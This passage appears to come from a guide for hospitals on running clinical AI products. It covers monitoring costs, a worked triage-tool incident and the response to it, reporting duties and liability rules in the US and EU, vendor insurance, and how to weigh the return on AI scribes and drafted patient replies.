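Other figures include work besides monitoring. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an academic health system that needed a ten-person team to install an ambient scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians, train them and fix problems. Wang and Wang searched studies of deployed AI for costs and found no monitoring figure that other hospitals could use. They also cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs.

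A hospital can make its own estimate from the hours involved. The figures below are assumptions for one sepsis score, except the chart review figure, which comes from the earlier contract example.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Checking the dashboard for an hour each week | 52 |
| Reviewing the charts of 60 sepsis patients each quarter | 160 |
| Testing two vendor updates | 40 |
| Annual audit | 60 |
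| Total | 312 |

At $100 an hour, this work costs $31,200 a year for a product that costs $100,000. Nine products that each needed as much work would take about 2,800 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. A scheduling tool needs far less monitoring than a sepsis score, but IHI warns that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor comprehensively.

A small hospital can begin by counting alerts and missing inputs. This takes minutes a week once someone has set up the report, and would reveal a broken data feed or a cut-off that has been reset. Reviewing the hospital's 40 sepsis cases a year takes about 27 hours at the same rate as above, but it would need a registry or pooled results to detect a small decline in accuracy.

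## Handling incidents, liability and withdrawal

Suppose an emergency department uses a triage tool that reads the nurse's arrival note and the patient's vital signs, then suggests an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse accepts the suggestion or changes it. The department sees 200 patients a day, 16 of whom speak through an interpreter. One Monday night the vendor installs an update that makes the tool faster by having it read only the first 300 characters of each note. Notes for patients with an interpreter open with a standard paragraph about the interpreter, so the tool now reads little about their symptoms.

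The hospital tested the update on old records, but they dated from before staff began using the standard paragraph. The monitoring dashboard doesn't reveal the problem either, because patients with an interpreter used to get four urgent ratings (level 1 or 2) a day and now get one, which lowers the department's daily total of urgent ratings from about 50 to 47, well within ordinary variation. Nine days pass before a nurse notices a man with chest pain who has waited 90 minutes because the software rated him a 4.

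### The first day

The nurse reports the case, and an analyst counts the ratings by group. Of the 144 patients with an interpreter since the update, about 36 should have had an urgent rating, and only nine did. The hospital then acts in this order:

| Time after the count | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The charge nurse switches the tool off for every patient |
| 10 minutes | Nurses reassess everyone in the waiting room, starting with patients who need an interpreter |
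| 1 hour | IT staff save the logs, inputs, settings and version number |
| 2 hours | The hospital calls the vendor and asks it to warn other customers |
| 4 hours | A clinician starts phoning patients who left before a doctor saw them |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends suspending an AI system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it on. A charge nurse can make that judgment without knowing what caused a fault. If one patient has been affected, she switches the tool off for everyone because the fault may affect others too.

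Going back to manual triage takes more staff time. If each patient needs two more minutes with a nurse, a department that sees 200 patients a day needs almost seven extra nursing hours, so it has to call in another nurse. The department also needs a printed copy of the triage scale and someone on each shift who has used the scale without the software.

IT staff save the records before the vendor changes anything, because restoring the old version might overwrite the logs needed to identify patients the new version assessed incorrectly. The Council suggests rehearsing the response with the vendor and agreeing in advance how fast the vendor must report incidents, for example within 2 to 24 hours depending on severity.

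### Finding and telling the patients

The hospital runs the previous version on the stored notes of all 144 patients, and that version rates 27 more of them urgent. Nurses had already overruled the software for nine of these, but the other 18 waited longer than they should have. Two clinicians read the charts of those 18 and find that 11 came to no apparent harm, four left without seeing a doctor, and three probably suffered harm, including the man with chest pain, who was having a heart attack.

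The old version also made mistakes, so the hospital shouldn't assume its ratings are correct. Staff also check all 144 patients for return visits, emergency admissions and deaths. After the vendor explains the 300-character limit, staff search for other notes that begin with a long standard text. They find that nurses use such a text for nursing-home residents, a group nobody had thought to check.

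A clinician should phone the patients who need care now, with an interpreter on the line, explain that a computer program helped decide how long they waited and that a change made it underrate some patients, and tell them what to do today. The 11 patients who came to no apparent harm should hear about it too, because they may have symptoms that were never charted. The hospital shouldn't wait for lawyers to settle who was at fault. Most American states keep a clinician's expression of sympathy out of court, but fewer protect an admission of fault, so the caller should stick to what the hospital knows.

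### Mandatory reports and the gap

If the triage tool is a regulated medical device, both the hospital and the vendor have reporting duties. The American rules are mainly in 21 CFR Part 803, and the European ones in Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death the device may have contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
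| US hospital | A serious injury | The manufacturer (the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| US manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent a substantial public health risk |
| EU manufacturer | A serious incident | National authority | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious public health threats |

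If the heart attack patient has lasting damage that earlier treatment might have prevented, the American hospital must report it to the vendor. The hospital has no federal duty to report the 11 patients who weren't harmed. But the vendor must report a malfunction that could seriously injure the next patient, and it can only do that if it knows about the malfunction, so the hospital should tell the vendor about all 18.

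Staff can easily miss a reportable case involving clinical AI because the harm can look like the effect of the patient's disease. Everyone suspects an infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose, but when a man with a heart attack is treated late, nobody may think of the software that put him in the queue.

These rules do not cover software that no regulator treats as a device, including many risk scores that hospitals build themselves and some software that only supports clinicians' decisions. A state may require the hospital to report a serious injury, but the report usually concerns the patient's care and may never reach another hospital running the same version. Federal privacy law requires a report only if the incident exposed patient data. Forty other hospitals could therefore keep using the faulty update, and no rule would require anyone to warn them.

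A contract can fill part of the gap by requiring the vendor to notify all its customers within a day of confirming a safety fault. Utah similarly requires Doctronic to tell the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy when it learns that a renewal led to an adverse health outcome. This requirement still misses cases where a patient goes to a local emergency department and never tells the company.

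### Restoring the tool or withdrawing it

The vendor offers to reinstall the old version the next day. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a shortened revalidation even for a version that worked before, because the hospital's systems may have changed since. The hospital runs the old version on its usual test set and on the 144 stored cases. It also permanently adds notes with standard paragraphs to the test set.

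After five days the hospital turns the tool back on, and for the next month it counts urgent ratings daily, separately for patients with and without an interpreter. The committee that approved the tool makes this decision and records its reasons. Withdrawing the tool would have been right if the vendor couldn't explain the fault or refused to support the old version long enough to build a proper fix.

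The five days without the tool also give the committee some evidence about whether it needs the tool. Nurses triaged about 1,000 patients by hand. If urgent patients waited no longer than usual, the product may not be worth its price, although this could also be because an extra nurse was on duty and everyone was unusually alert.

### Who is liable in the United States

A patient who sues for *negligence* has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in that position would have done, and so caused his injury. The heart attack patient could make a case against three parties:

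| Party | His argument | The likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | She accepted a 4 for a man who described chest pain | She followed the hospital's procedure and had little time |
| Hospital | It is answerable for its nurse, and its test left out notes like his | It tested the update, and the vendor never mentioned the character limit |
| Vendor | It shortened what the software read without checking the effect | The nurse was supposed to check, and the hospital wrote the long paragraph |

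All three defenses have some merit, and a jury could divide the blame. The patient must also show that treatment 90 minutes earlier would have left him better off, which his cardiologist may be unable to say with confidence.

In a *product liability* claim, a patient can argue that the product itself had a dangerous design or lacked a necessary warning. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Makers of drugs and devices can often argue that they only had to warn the clinician, who was then responsible for using the information. The vendor of a triage tool could try the same argument, which would work better if the vendor had disclosed the tool's relevant limitation.

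How courts will apply these rules to clinical AI is uncertain. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts "have not worked that out, mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes, but Mello said it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would have the same responsibility.

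### The new European rules

Directive 2024/2853 makes it easier for a European patient to sue the vendor. It treats software as a product, even if the customer only uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, so the patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

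The directive fits the triage incident closely. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the defect arose after it sold the product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the manufacturer can't use that defense if the defect came from an update within its control. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and presume the product was defective if the vendor refuses. The patient has three years to claim after learning of the damage, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

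Only individuals can claim under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), so a hospital can't use it to recover its own losses. The directive leaves claims based on fault or contract to national law. The patient can therefore still sue the hospital or the nurse for negligence under his country's rules. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

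A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer. Eversheds Sutherland points out that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. A hospital that rewrites a model's instructions and shares the result with neighboring hospitals should ask a lawyer whether this rule applies.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several will probably be late. In early September, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany published its act on October 27. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by December 4, according to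 Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient suing a vendor in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on the older national law.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from December 9. A triage tool installed in 2025 stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update after that date may bring it under the new ones. A hospital should ask its vendor which updates the company regards as substantial.

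National laws will still differ. For example, Germany lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order people outside a lawsuit to hand over evidence. They could presumably order a hospital to produce its triage logs in a patient's case against the vendor, which is another reason to keep the logs in good order.

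Italy has gone further with a decree in force since September 30. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a person harmed by AI can benefit from a presumption that the system caused the harm and can sue the liability insurer directly. Failing to provide required human oversight of a high-risk system can also be a crime if it endangers someone's life.

The United Kingdom has not yet changed its liability law. Its Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

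### Does approval move liability to the clinician?

Critics of human review, such as Toro-Tobon and colleagues with their thyroid example, argue that requiring a clinician's approval moves liability from the company to her. Once she approves an output, it becomes her decision, and a court will judge her by what a careful clinician would have done. The vendor can point to instructions to check everything. But the experiments with planted errors suggest that even a conscientious clinician will miss many of them. The triage nurse had no way to know that the software had stopped reading after 300 characters, yet she would bear the legal risk of a fault that only the vendor could have prevented.

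The reply is that patients need a named person to answer for the decision. A pharmacist with a doubt can phone that person, a licensing board can discipline them, and a patient can sue them without first working out which of several companies wrote the faulty code. Someone whose license is at stake also has a strong reason to stop a product they distrust. Utah has adopted this view. According to the state's FAQ, every prescription in its pilots is issued under the license of a physician, who is the prescriber of record.

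Naming a physician on the prescription helps a patient after an injury, but it prevents injuries only if that physician can influence what the software does. In the last stage of the Doctronic pilot, the physician will be the prescriber of record for thousands of renewals she has never read. She can still protect those patients if she sets the protocol and can suspend the agent. If she can do neither, the company is only using her license. A hospital should therefore assign responsibility to someone with real control over the software, such as the head of the emergency department, and make the vendor pay for faults that a reviewer couldn't have seen.

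### Whom the public blames

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people assign blame for a missed diagnosis. Participants, most of them in the United Kingdom, received accounts that differed in who had made the diagnosis. In the first study, 299 people blamed the hospital most when AI had worked alone, less when a physician and AI had worked together, and least when a physician had worked alone.

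The second study, with 602 participants, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. In the *interactive* version, the physician took a substantive part in the diagnosis. In the other two, she had a smaller role, such as reviewing only the areas the AI had flagged. Higher numbers mean that participants held the hospital more responsible or were more likely to act against it.

| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
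|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| "Autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| "Sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

When a physician was substantively involved, blame and complaints fell to about the same level as for a physician alone. More limited review made no significant difference compared with having no physician. Participants were somewhat less inclined to sue after interactive collaboration, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068).

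This suggests that a token review may not protect a hospital's reputation. But the participants were reacting to a story, and people who say they would sue often don't. The ratings also cover only the hospital, so some of the blame it lost may have shifted to the physician, which would fit the critics' argument. The study didn't test whether interactive review catches more errors.

### Indemnity, caps and insurance

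The patient's claim is separate from the contract between hospital and vendor. An *indemnity* in that contract is one party's promise to cover the other's losses and legal costs. It determines who pays in the end, but doesn't reduce what the patient can claim. A *liability cap* limits how much a party must pay under the contract.

A liability cap can remove most of the value of a generous indemnity. Suppose the heart attack patient settles with the hospital for $1.5 million, and an arbitrator finds the vendor 60% responsible. The vendor's share is $900,000. If the contract caps its liability at one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $800,000. Morgan Lewis advises buyers to consider which losses the cap should exclude, such as those from patient-safety events, privacy violations and gross negligence. The contract should also state who pays legal fees while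 the parties dispute the cause.

A small vendor may be unable to pay what it owes, so the hospital should ask to see its insurance. Morgan Lewis suggests cover for technology errors, cyber incidents and malpractice claims. The annual limit matters because one bad update can injure patients at every customer at once. If 40 hospitals each had a $900,000 claim against a vendor with a $5 million limit, the policy would cover about 14% of the total. Many policies also pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. A vendor that closes in March may leave nothing for a patient who sues in June, unless it has bought extended cover. The hospital should also ask its own insurer in writing whether its malpractice policy excludes care that involved AI.

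Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself and holds it to the same standard as a doctor. This gives an injured patient a better chance of being compensated, but it can't determine whether the company is legally responsible. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the policy may influence how courts and regulators think about that question.

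In March, Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School. She also found the state's contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injured a patient, TechTarget reported. The contract preserves every legal remedy that a harmed patient already had, but its indemnity clause protects two state offices and not patients.

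The state's FAQ now addresses part of her criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. Before enrolling a patient, they must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure themselves. But the FAQ gives no minimum amount, and a self-insured company can pay claims only if it has the money. The word "broadly" could also leave room for narrower disclaimers. A hospital buying a similar agent should ask for the insurance policy and read its exclusions.

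### Planned withdrawal

A hospital may also drop a product because the vendor discontinues it, a better one becomes available, or the benefits never appear. With 12 to 18 months' notice, the hospital can run the replacement silently beside the old product and compare their outputs on the same patients. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises asking the vendor when full support and security fixes will end, since using the product after security fixes end exposes the hospital to attack.

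AI products are discontinued suddenly more often than ordinary software, according to the Council. A promise of a year's notice is of little use if the vendor goes bankrupt and stops paying for its servers. The hospital should export its logs every month instead of relying on a final handover. It can ask the vendor to leave a copy of the software with a third party, but a small hospital probably couldn't run it.

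Before the contract ends, hospital staff list all the data the vendor holds, including the text that clinicians typed in and the record of when they overruled the software. They check that the exported files are complete and open without the vendor's tools. The vendor should destroy its copies, including backups, only after this check, because a patient may sue years later and the logs may be the only evidence of what the software displayed. If a claim is already under way, the hospital should tell the vendor in writing to destroy nothing until both sides' lawyers agree. IT staff also have to cancel the vendor's passwords and connections, which otherwise remain a way into the hospital's network.

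Clinicians must be able to work without the product on the day it stops. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill doctors lose while using AI, so a hospital should test its own staff's skills. The emergency department could switch the triage tool off for one planned shift every three months, with an extra nurse on duty, and have an experienced colleague rate 30 of the patients independently. New nurses should learn manual triage before they see the software's suggestions. If the department can't get through the planned shift safely, it isn't ready for an outage and should fix that before it renews the contract.

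## Tracking return on investment

A hospital that could manage without a product still has to decide whether it is worth keeping. To do that, the hospital has to compare everything it spends on the product, including staff time, with the benefits it would not have had otherwise.

### What a product costs

The license fee is the easiest cost to find. The invented figures below are for a note-drafting tool used by 100 clinicians whose time is worth $150 an hour.

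| Cost | How the hospital calculates it | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| License | $200 per clinician per month | $240,000 |
| Integration | $60,000 to connect it to the health record, spread over three years | $20,000 |
| Training | Three hours per clinician, spread over three years | $15,000 |
| Human review | Already included in the time clinicians spend on notes | – |
| Monitoring | Experts check 400 notes a quarter, at five minutes each | $20,000 |
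| Follow-up care | Very little for a note drafter | – |
| Total | | $295,000 |

The total comes to $2,950 per clinician, about a fifth of which is for expenses other than the license. Other products have very different costs. Reviewing all of the renewal agent's requests would take almost 17 physician hours a day and cost more than $900,000 a year. An AI image reader may need little extra review but lead to further tests for hundreds of patients.

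### Four kinds of benefit

A hospital should record cash savings, extra revenue, freed time and health benefits separately, because a single total can make a product look profitable when it isn't.

Cash savings are payments the hospital no longer makes, such as fees for a transcription service it has canceled. Extra revenue comes from seeing more patients or billing more for each one. It isn't all profit, since an extra visit also takes a nurse's time and a room.

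Saved time is the easiest benefit to exaggerate. If 100 clinicians each save ten minutes a day, a vendor can value that time at $150 an hour and claim a daily benefit of $2,500, even though the hospital's payroll stays the same. The hospital gains money only if it cuts overtime or the clinicians see more patients. If they see more patients, it should count either the added revenue or the value of the time, not both. Going home ten minutes earlier benefits clinicians but doesn't change the hospital's finances.

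Hospitals can best measure health benefits by counting the patients who benefited, such as those who received antibiotics an hour sooner. They can then calculate how much they paid for the AI per patient helped.

### Baselines and comparison groups

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that drop the scribes caused. Clinicians may have signed up when their workload was at its worst and would have felt better a month later anyway. The health systems may also have hired staff or shortened their note templates. According to O'Kane and colleagues, most studies of time spent on notes with scribes lacked a control group.

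A comparison group shows what would have happened without the product:

effect = change among users − change among the comparison group

Suppose clinicians with a scribe cut their time on notes from 90 minutes a day to 75, while those still waiting for one go from 90 to 84 because of a new template. The scribe accounts for nine of the 15 minutes saved.

The comparison is fairest if the hospital chooses at random who gets the product first. Most hospitals can't launch a product everywhere on the same day anyway, so randomizing the order often adds little cost. With 60 clinicians, staff could draw lots to form three groups of 20 that start in January, March and May. Each group serves as a comparison until it starts. Researchers at UW Health in Wisconsin used this approach, called a stepped-wedge design, for their scribe trial. They published the trial's framework and protocols separately, according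 to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, so other hospitals can adapt them.

If colleagues share an inbox, the hospital should randomize whole clinics. A small clinic could turn message drafts on and off in alternate weeks, although this would work badly for an AI scribe that clinicians need weeks to learn.

The hospital should measure results for every clinician who was offered the product, including those who stopped using it. Otherwise the results describe only the clinicians who liked it. The hospital also needs to collect baseline data before anyone starts using the product, because it can't properly measure last year's waiting time for antibiotics, for example, if the records don't contain it.

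### Message drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the New York study of 75 staff, found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of messages received no reply, so the 19.4% probably covers only messages that someone answered. If so, only about 4% of all drafts ended up in a reply. Rewriting the software's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Drafts cut the time patients waited for an answer by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps to send a reply.

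Live studies have not found that AI-drafted replies save staff time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 162 clinicians who used 20% of the drafts. The time they spent reading and writing messages didn't change, but they reported less exhaustion and a lower task load. In another pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits.

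*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* compared 52 San Diego physicians who received AI-drafted replies (25 immediately and 27 later) with 70 who did not. It found that physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies, but took as long as before to reply.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations mentioned earlier, used about 144,000 of them to train models and tested drafts on sets of only 100 to 300 messages. It compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best models would have reduced clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what clinicians wrote, but about 80% of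 its text had no match in their replies.

The headline of Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) goes beyond the Dartmouth study, which didn't measure editing time or test drafts in live care. The study's method may also undervalue drafts, because a clinician may be willing to send a reply that differs from the one she would have written. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the draft saved only 24% of the edits. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from differences between clinicians, so a better general-purpose model may not remove it.

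A hospital can estimate its own gain from three numbers:

net time = drafts × (share used × seconds saved − share unused × seconds to read)

Suppose software writes 50,000 drafts a year. Staff use 20% of them, saving 60 seconds each time, and spend 10 seconds reading each of the others. The 10,000 used drafts save 167 hours, but staff spend 111 hours reading the 40,000 unused ones, so the net saving is about 56 hours. At $150 an hour, that is worth about $8,300 before any fee. The table changes one assumption at a time.

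| Assumption | Net hours | Value before any fee |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 56 | $8,300 |
| The software skips 30,000 messages that need no reply | 139 | $20,800 |
| Each used draft saves 40 seconds instead of 60 | 0 | $0 |
| Staff use 12% of drafts | −22 | −$3,300 |
| Staff use 4% of drafts | −100 | −$15,000 |

Removing unneeded drafts more than doubles the gain, even if the remaining drafts are no better. At ten cents a draft, it would also cut the fee from $5,000 to $2,000. The risk is small because staff still see every message and write the reply by hand if the software wrongly skips one.

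With these timings, staff have to use at least one draft in seven for the hospital to break even. The 60 seconds is the weakest assumption, since the live studies found no reduction in reply time. Even if the hospital saved the 56 hours, they would be hard to use, because spread across 100 clinicians they come to 33 minutes each per year. If the drafts make answering messages less tiring, that may be a better reason to buy them.

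### AI visit notes

The evidence for AI scribes is better. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no scribe. Physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX Copilot was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect in those visits may have been larger.

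The Wisconsin trial, which covered 66 clinicians over 24 weeks, found a bigger saving, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes. They also seemed to work half an hour less outside normal hours, but that result was no longer significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of days.

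In an earlier trial at Providence, a health system in the western United States, clinicians spent 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, TechTarget reported. By contrast, *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, puts the saving from AI scribes and coding tools at about two hours per physician *a year*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the trials, since the Wisconsin figure would come to about 79 hours over 220 working days.

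Both 2025 trials also found signs of less burnout. In the Wisconsin trial, the score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. In the other trial, DAX users' exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, even though they did not clearly save time. Correcting a note may be less tiring than writing one. But the clinicians rated themselves and knew whether they had a scribe. The trials were also too short to show whether fewer clinicians quit, which is how lower burnout would save a hospital money.

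A hospital shouldn't expect to match these results. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled the studies, rated the evidence that AI scribes save time as low certainty. The range of effects on burnout it predicted for a new setting included no improvement.

The largest comparison, of more than 8,500 clinicians at five academic medical centers, was not randomized. The roughly 1,800 who used AI scribes spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift but only 13 minutes less in the health record overall, according to mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. Some of the time saved on notes apparently went to other work in the record. These clinicians also saw 1.7% more patients a week, which brought in at least $167 more per month.

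Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, which covers the same study, also reports that time spent in the record outside working hours didn't differ significantly between the groups. Only 32% of users used the scribe in more than half of their visits. These frequent users cut their documentation time three times as much as scribe users overall, though they may use the scribe often because it suits their work.

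In UCSF's own study of 1,565 physicians, those who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure Medicare uses to price services, an increase worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Customers of the scribe company Suki reported far larger gains, including one health system that gained $1,004 per clinician per month after paying the subscription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains from Suki AI*. That system's patient volume had also risen by 18%, which a scribe may not fully explain. Hospitals with disappointing results are also less likely to appear in a vendor's success stories.

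In the example with 100 clinicians, UCSF's figure would just cover the cost of $2,950 per clinician, but the five-center figure of about $2,000 a year would not. If the hospital valued the 13 minutes a day at $150 an hour, it could add more than $7,000 per clinician and report an excellent return, although it would never receive most of that money.

### Better records or higher bills

A clinic charges more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and the doctor's note has to justify the charge. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge* describes three ways AI scribes raise revenue. They record complexity that tired doctors used to leave out, they prompt doctors to add diagnoses discussed during the visit, and they give doctors time to see more patients.

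At UCSF, visits rose by 2.8% and billing units by 5.8%, so about half of the gain in billing came from extra visits and the rest from billing more per visit. UCSF's researchers couldn't tell whether doctors were doing more or coding the same work differently. Insurers denied no more claims than before, but an insurer can pay a claim without checking that the diagnosis was right.

Insurers say they are paying more for the same care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more intensive hospital coding cost its member companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from about 55,000 additional cases that hospitals classified as complex. Where coding grew fastest, hospitals classified more bowel operations as complex, but these patients received intensive care, transfusions and repeat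 surgery at similar or lower rates.

The American Hospital Association replied that patients are older and sicker and that AI improves the accuracy of records. Sicker patients should need more intensive care, so the first explanation doesn't fit the bowel operations well. Better record-keeping is a more plausible explanation, because AI could be recording conditions that hospitals used to leave out. Companies that sell billing tools also point to years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

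The insurers' figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. They also mostly cover hospital stays, where coding software searches the chart for extra diagnoses, rather than clinic visits with a scribe. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes an analysis of clinic visits at six health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. All six shifted toward higher-paid visit codes between 2018 and 2024. But the Peterson institute notes that complex visits had been increasing for a decade, partly because patients are aging. Its director told Axios that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, didn't exist yet.

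Both sides can be partly right, because an accurate record can raise the price of a visit without changing the patient's care. The hospital then earns more at the expense of whoever pays. The institute says that more intensive coding would push up health spending "even if accurate". The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation as one of the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the institute again concluded in October that scribes and billing tools were raising costs.

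A hospital can investigate its own share of the increase. Coders who don't know which notes involved AI could check 200 visits with an added diagnosis to see whether the doctor discussed the condition and did anything about it. If the record doesn't support the diagnosis, the hospital may have to repay the insurer.

The hospital should also list revenue from higher codes separately from revenue from extra visits, because the revenue from higher codes may not last. Some insurers have begun paying less for all visits billed at high levels. Half of UCSF's gain came from higher billing per visit. Without that half, UCSF would keep about $1,500 a year per physician, half of what the scribe costs in the earlier example.

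### Care the product creates

Products that find disease create work for other departments. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care told the conference covered by Becker's Hospital Review that before launching software to analyze echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart), Stanford would calculate how many more cardiologists it needed. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, said that AI may detect a risk of heart disease on a CT scan or an electrocardiogram, but the patient then has to wait for an echocardiogram and again for an appointment to act on it.

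Suppose software reads 20,000 electrocardiograms a year and flags 5% of them, creating 1,000 requests for echocardiograms. If the heart clinic has ten spare slots a week, it can scan 520 patients in the first year and would need another 48 weeks to scan the remaining 480. If one in five flagged patients has the disease, about 96 of those still waiting have it and know that something may be wrong. At $250 each, the 1,000 scans cost $250,000, which may be several times the software's license fee.

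The hospital can raise the cut-off, hire another sonographer or use the software only for high-risk patients. It should check who is sicker before letting flagged patients move ahead of others in the queue. A hospital that bills for each echocardiogram may record the same scans as revenue, so it should also report how many changed a patient's treatment.

The value of an imaging product depends heavily on where a hospital uses it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year with two radiologists per mammogram has 40,000 readings, so the same cut would save 17,600. At one minute per reading and $250 an hour, that is 293 hours, or about $73,000 a year, if the hospital can then pay for fewer radiologist sessions. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to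 save.

At the trial's detection rates, the Swedish approach would also find about 28 more cancers a year among those 20,000 women. Finding them is probably worth more than the radiologists' time, but the hospital would have to treat them, and some might never have caused harm. Anyone using a published economic evaluation instead of a local estimate should check whether it includes operating costs, since many don't.

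### Continue, renegotiate or stop

When the hospital buys the product, it should write down how it will decide whether to renew the contract. It should make that decision early enough to test a replacement before the contract renews.

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Continue | Errors reaching patients are within the hospital's limit, and a cautious estimate of the benefits exceeds next year's costs |
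| Renegotiate | The product is safe, but it is worth buying only at a lower price or for some of its users |
| Stop | The vendor can't bring errors within the limit, the hospital can't provide the follow-up care, or even a generous estimate of the benefits falls short of the costs |

Only future costs matter at renewal. The scribe for 100 clinicians cost $295,000 a year including setup, but the hospital has already paid for integration and training, so another year costs $260,000, or $2,600 per clinician. If each clinician brings in $2,000 in extra visits and the hospital keeps half of that after paying for staff and rooms, the hospital loses $1,600 per clinician. Each clinician saves 13 minutes a day and so spends about 48 fewer hours a year in the record, which means the hospital pays about $33 for each hour saved. Many would consider that a good price for relieving a tired physician.

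The hospital may be able to get the same benefit for less money. If about a third of the clinicians use the scribe for most of their visits, the hospital could keep 40 of its 100 licenses and save $144,000 a year. It could also ask for a lower price or tie part of the fee to results, with the safeguards described earlier.

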